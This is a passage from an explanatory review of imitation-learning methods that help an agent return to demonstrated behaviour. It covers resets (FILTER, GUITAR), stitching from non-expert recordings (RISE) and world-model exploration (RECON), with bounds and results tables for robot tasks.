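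Practice from resets still has an advantage over cloning, because the agent sees the consequences of its actions. In one of Swamy and colleagues' examples, the expert stays in the middle of three rows, and the agent earns reward in the top two. If the agent's policy for the second step sometimes moves it down a row, the agent learns through practice to move up first, so that it still ends in a rewarded row. A clone would copy the expert and go straight ahead, and the same slip would then take it to the bottom row, where it earns no reward.

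FILTER, a practical version of this approach, mixes runs reset to demonstrated states with runs from the usual start. On four of five simulated tasks, it learned much faster than the same method without resets. Resetting every run worked best in large mazes, but resetting only half worked better for walking robots. This is perhaps because the robots also had to learn to reach the demonstrated states from their usual start, for example by accelerating before copying the expert's stride.

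An agent that starts far from the demonstrations has much more to learn about getting back to them. In the corridor, an agent reset to cell 0 learns to copy the expert there, but not what to do at cell 500. It may stray a few cells outwards and learn to return, but as it gets better at coming back, it visits the cells further out less often.

Resets also require a simulator, or an environment that someone can rearrange by hand before each run.

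### When the agent cannot copy the expert

A robot with different joints or fewer sensors than the expert may be unable to do what the expert did, a problem researchers call misspecification. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask when such a robot can still avoid compounding errors without an enormous amount of practice. Resetting it to the expert's states can waste effort. A humanoid may learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but be unable to reach that point. A robot arm may bring a peg close to a hole but lack the sense of touch needed to insert it.

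Some assumption is necessary because, without one, the practice required can grow with the number of candidate policies, even if the agent can ask for the expert's Q-values. A small number of demonstrations may be enough in principle, but the method that achieves this compares every pair of candidate policies, which means about 500 billion comparisons for a million policies.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore assume that the agent's policies are flexible enough to improve in the states the expert visited. Suppose that choosing the best action in each of these states would raise the agent's expected reward by 0.5 on average, but the best policy it can carry out would raise it by only 0.4. The difference is 0.1. The largest such difference, over all the policies and rewards that training might produce, is the policy completeness error, ε_Π. With unlimited expert data, they prove that the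 agent's shortfall relative to the expert is at most

H · ε_Π + H² · ε + H · √(ln|R| / n)

where H is the number of steps, ε is the error left in policy training, |R| is the number of candidate rewards and n is the number of reward updates. More practice shrinks the second and third terms, but only a more capable agent can shrink the first.

If ε_Π stays constant as tasks get longer, the first term grows linearly instead of quadratically. But the constant has to be small. The agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step, so the shortfall over 100 steps can never exceed 100, and an ε_Π of 1 already makes the bound useless.

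Their second result concerns where to reset the agent. The resets should cover the states that the agent's best available policy would visit, which may not be the expert's states. To measure coverage, they divide how often that policy visits each state by how often the state appears in the extra data used for resets, then take the largest ratio. If the policy spends 2% of its time in a state that makes up 0.5% of the data, the ratio for that state is 4. The extra data are more useful when the largest ratio is low, and it is infinite if the data lack a state that the policy visits.

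They tested their method, GUITAR, on a four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze. When a barrier blocked the expert's route, only GUITAR learned to solve the maze by practice. It reset the robot to states from a different route, while FILTER reset it to the expert's states and failed. When a time limit kept the robot out of the second half of the maze, GUITAR learned faster than FILTER. But the extra data in these tests came from the best policy available to the robot, which a designer would not normally have.

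In another version of the paper, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues add a test in a larger maze. Resetting the agent to short demonstrations, which lay closer to the goals, worked about as well as resetting it to all the demonstrations, but resetting it to only the long ones failed.

The coverage condition also helps explain why resetting the agent to demonstrated states is not enough when it starts far from them, although the theorem assumes that the agent and the expert start in the same place. The best policy from cell 500 passes through cells 499 to 1, none of which appear in the demonstrations. If a simulator could place the agent in any cell, the agent could practise from cell 1, then cell 2, and so on. That would take about 1,000 comparisons between actions, whereas wandering takes 750,000 steps on average. But the designer would have to know which states lie on the way back, and these are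 much harder to identify for a car in a field.

For some of their walking robots, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues replaced resets with a cloned policy that ran for a random number of steps before the agent took over. This removes the need for a special simulator, but it would not help an agent starting from cell 500, because the clone could not find the demonstrated region either.

### Stitching a route from other recordings

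Huang, Scalise and colleagues (2025), in *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning*, teach the agent to return to the demonstrated states using recordings that are easy to collect. These may show a person moving objects around without completing the task, a failed attempt, or the robot's own earlier runs. Their method (RISE) uses SQIL's constant rewards of 1 and 0, but it learns entirely from stored data.

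Suppose one recording runs from cell 500 to cell 250 and another from cell 250 to cell 0. Training on the second recording spreads value from the demonstrated region back to cell 250, and training on the first spreads it back to cell 500. The agent can then follow a complete route that no single recording contains, which researchers call stitching.

At cell 500, a step towards the demonstrations is still worth only 0.013 more than a step away. But RISE picks the action with the highest Q-value from several proposed by a policy cloned from all the data, rather than using the exp(Q) rule. Even a tiny advantage is therefore enough if the values are accurate.

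Stitching is harder when states are camera images or exact positions, because two recordings almost never contain the same state. Huang and colleagues found that the Q-values were usually sensible close to the data and that the cloned policy was the weak point. The policy proposed only actions very similar to those recorded in each state, so it often missed the action that would lead from one recording to another.

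RISE broadens these proposals in two ways. It penalises the clone's weights so that the clone treats similar states alike. It also finds pairs of states that are similar according to a pretrained image network, and trains the clone to propose each state's recorded action in the other state. Too much broadening makes the robot imprecise, so the designer has to know which parts of a task can tolerate imprecision.

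The table gives success rates when the extra data are either play data, which show objects being moved around without a goal, or failed attempts. In the play-data tests, the objects started in a wider area than in the expert's recordings. "Selected segments" is an earlier method that clones the parts of the extra data that lead to expert states.

| Task and extra data | Cloning expert data | Cloning all data | Selected segments | RISE without broadening | RISE |
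|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg, play | 18.7% | 0% | 35.3% | 19.6% | 50.7% |
| Assembly, play | 14.7% | 2.0% | 43.3% | 16.3% | 70.7% |
| Assembly with tipping, play | 0% | 0% | 9.3% | 8.0% | 51.3% |
| Threading, play | 17.3% | 0% | 20.3% | 9.8% | 22.7% |
| Assembly with tipping, failures | 20.0% | 23.3% | 22.7% | 35.7% | 36.0% |
| Lampshade, play (real robot) | 17.5% | 45.0% | 57.5% | 10.0% | 82.5% |
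| Cloth folding, play (real robot) | 0% | 8.0% | 12.0% | 16.0% | 24.0% |
| Furniture leg, failures (real robot) | 25.0% | 0% | 30.0% | 0% | 50.0% |

With play data, the constant reward alone rarely did much better than cloning the expert. Most of the improvement came from broadening the proposals. SQIL scored 0% on most of these tasks, but Huang and colleagues ran it without the practice it normally needs.

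These results are good evidence that a constant reward can work from starts the expert never used. However, the play data covered much of the wider area, so the starts were unfamiliar only relative to the demonstrations. Huang and colleagues report that the two kinds of data sometimes failed to overlap even after broadening, so no route could be stitched together from them.

One set of play data can serve several tasks. The data for the peg task also raised success at a related hook task from 18% to 48%. The robot can also add its own data. Huang and colleagues added its successful runs to the expert data and its failures to the rest. After two rounds, success had risen from 26% to 49% at assembly and from 20% to 60% at the lampshade task. This method requires someone to judge which runs succeeded.

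### Exploring where the agent can still return

When no such recordings exist, the agent has to collect the data itself. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this, RECON, in *Beyond Conservatism*. It uses a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond to the agent's actions, so the agent can train mostly on predicted runs.

RECON builds on an earlier method, CMIL, which rewards the agent with

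D − 10U

where D is a discriminator's score and U measures how much ten versions of the model's prediction disagree. The penalty keeps the agent from exploiting errors in the model. But it also keeps the agent out of states where the model is poor, so the agent never collects the data that would improve it.

RECON keeps this cautious policy for the task and adds a second policy, the explorer, with the reward

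D + 10U · G

G estimates whether the cautious policy could recover from the state where the explorer's imagined run ends. RECON rolls out the cautious policy for five imagined steps from that state and takes the highest discriminator score from the last three. If the policy's usual score is 0.5, a score of 0.6 gives a G of 0.88, while 0.3 gives 0.02. The explorer therefore gets a large bonus only for uncertain states from which the agent can probably return to expert-like behaviour.

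Chen and colleagues tested RECON from camera images on two simulated walking robots, two mazes and four robot-arm tasks. For each task, all methods had the same demonstrations and the same amount of real practice. RECON began with 5,000 random steps, after which the explorer acted for 150 of the 500 steps in each full episode. Only the cautious policy acted in the tests. The table shows averages over three training runs, with scores for the walking robots and success rates for the other tasks.

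| Task | CMIL, normal | RECON, normal | CMIL, delayed actions | RECON, delayed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper Stand | 906 | 909 | 409 | 596 |
| Walker Run | 421 | 594 | 133 | 185 |
| Open drawer | 100% | 100% | 95% | 97% |
| Close faucet | 30% | 70% | 5% | 85% |
| Press handle | 75% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Hammer | 0% | 2.5% | 8% | 26% |
| U-shaped maze | 40% | 45% | 37% | 44% |
| Point maze | 41% | 100% | 30% | 100% |

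The gain is clearest in the point maze, where CMIL's agent often slid into the wall at one of the turns and had little experience of correcting this. Some other results are noisier. RECON did better with delayed actions than without them on three of the four arm tasks, which is hard to explain except by chance. It also did worse than CMIL on the drawer and hammer tasks when the researchers disturbed the robot with sudden pushes or changed its physics.

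Exploration is worthwhile only if it stays relevant to the demonstrations. Removing G made the explorer seek out any uncertain state, and performance declined later in training, most clearly on Walker Run and in the point maze.

The same restriction limits RECON's use for distant starts. If the discriminator recognises only the demonstrated region, an agent at cell 50 cannot return to it within five steps, so G is close to 0 and the explorer gets almost no bonus there. In the point maze, RECON moved exploration away from distant states and towards those near the expert's. In that maze, looking further ahead predicted recovery more accurately, but a world model's errors build up over longer imagined runs.

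### What each approach needs

| Approach | What it needs | What the reward must do far from the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Resets | A way to place the agent in chosen states, including states on the way back | Nothing, if resets cover the route |
| RISE | Recordings that connect the start to the demonstrations | Nothing, since 0 is enough |
| RECON | Real practice and a world model that is accurate over several steps | Recognise expert-like behaviour a few steps away |
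| Far-reaching reward | Practice, and a correct assumption about which states are closer to the expert | Rise towards the demonstrations |

These approaches can compensate for each other's weaknesses. Resets and extra recordings can remove the agent's need to search for a route, but value still shrinks with distance, so a reward that rises as the agent nears the demonstrations would still give it a stronger signal.

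A reward that covers distant states, in turn, needs data from those states to ensure that it rises towards the demonstrations. A recording that runs from cell 500 to the demonstrated region shows how many steps it took to get there, so a progress reward could learn from that count instead of assigning no value to the cells along the way. FILTER and RECON already combine a learned reward with a change in what the agent practises, but neither was tested with an agent that starts far from the demonstrations.
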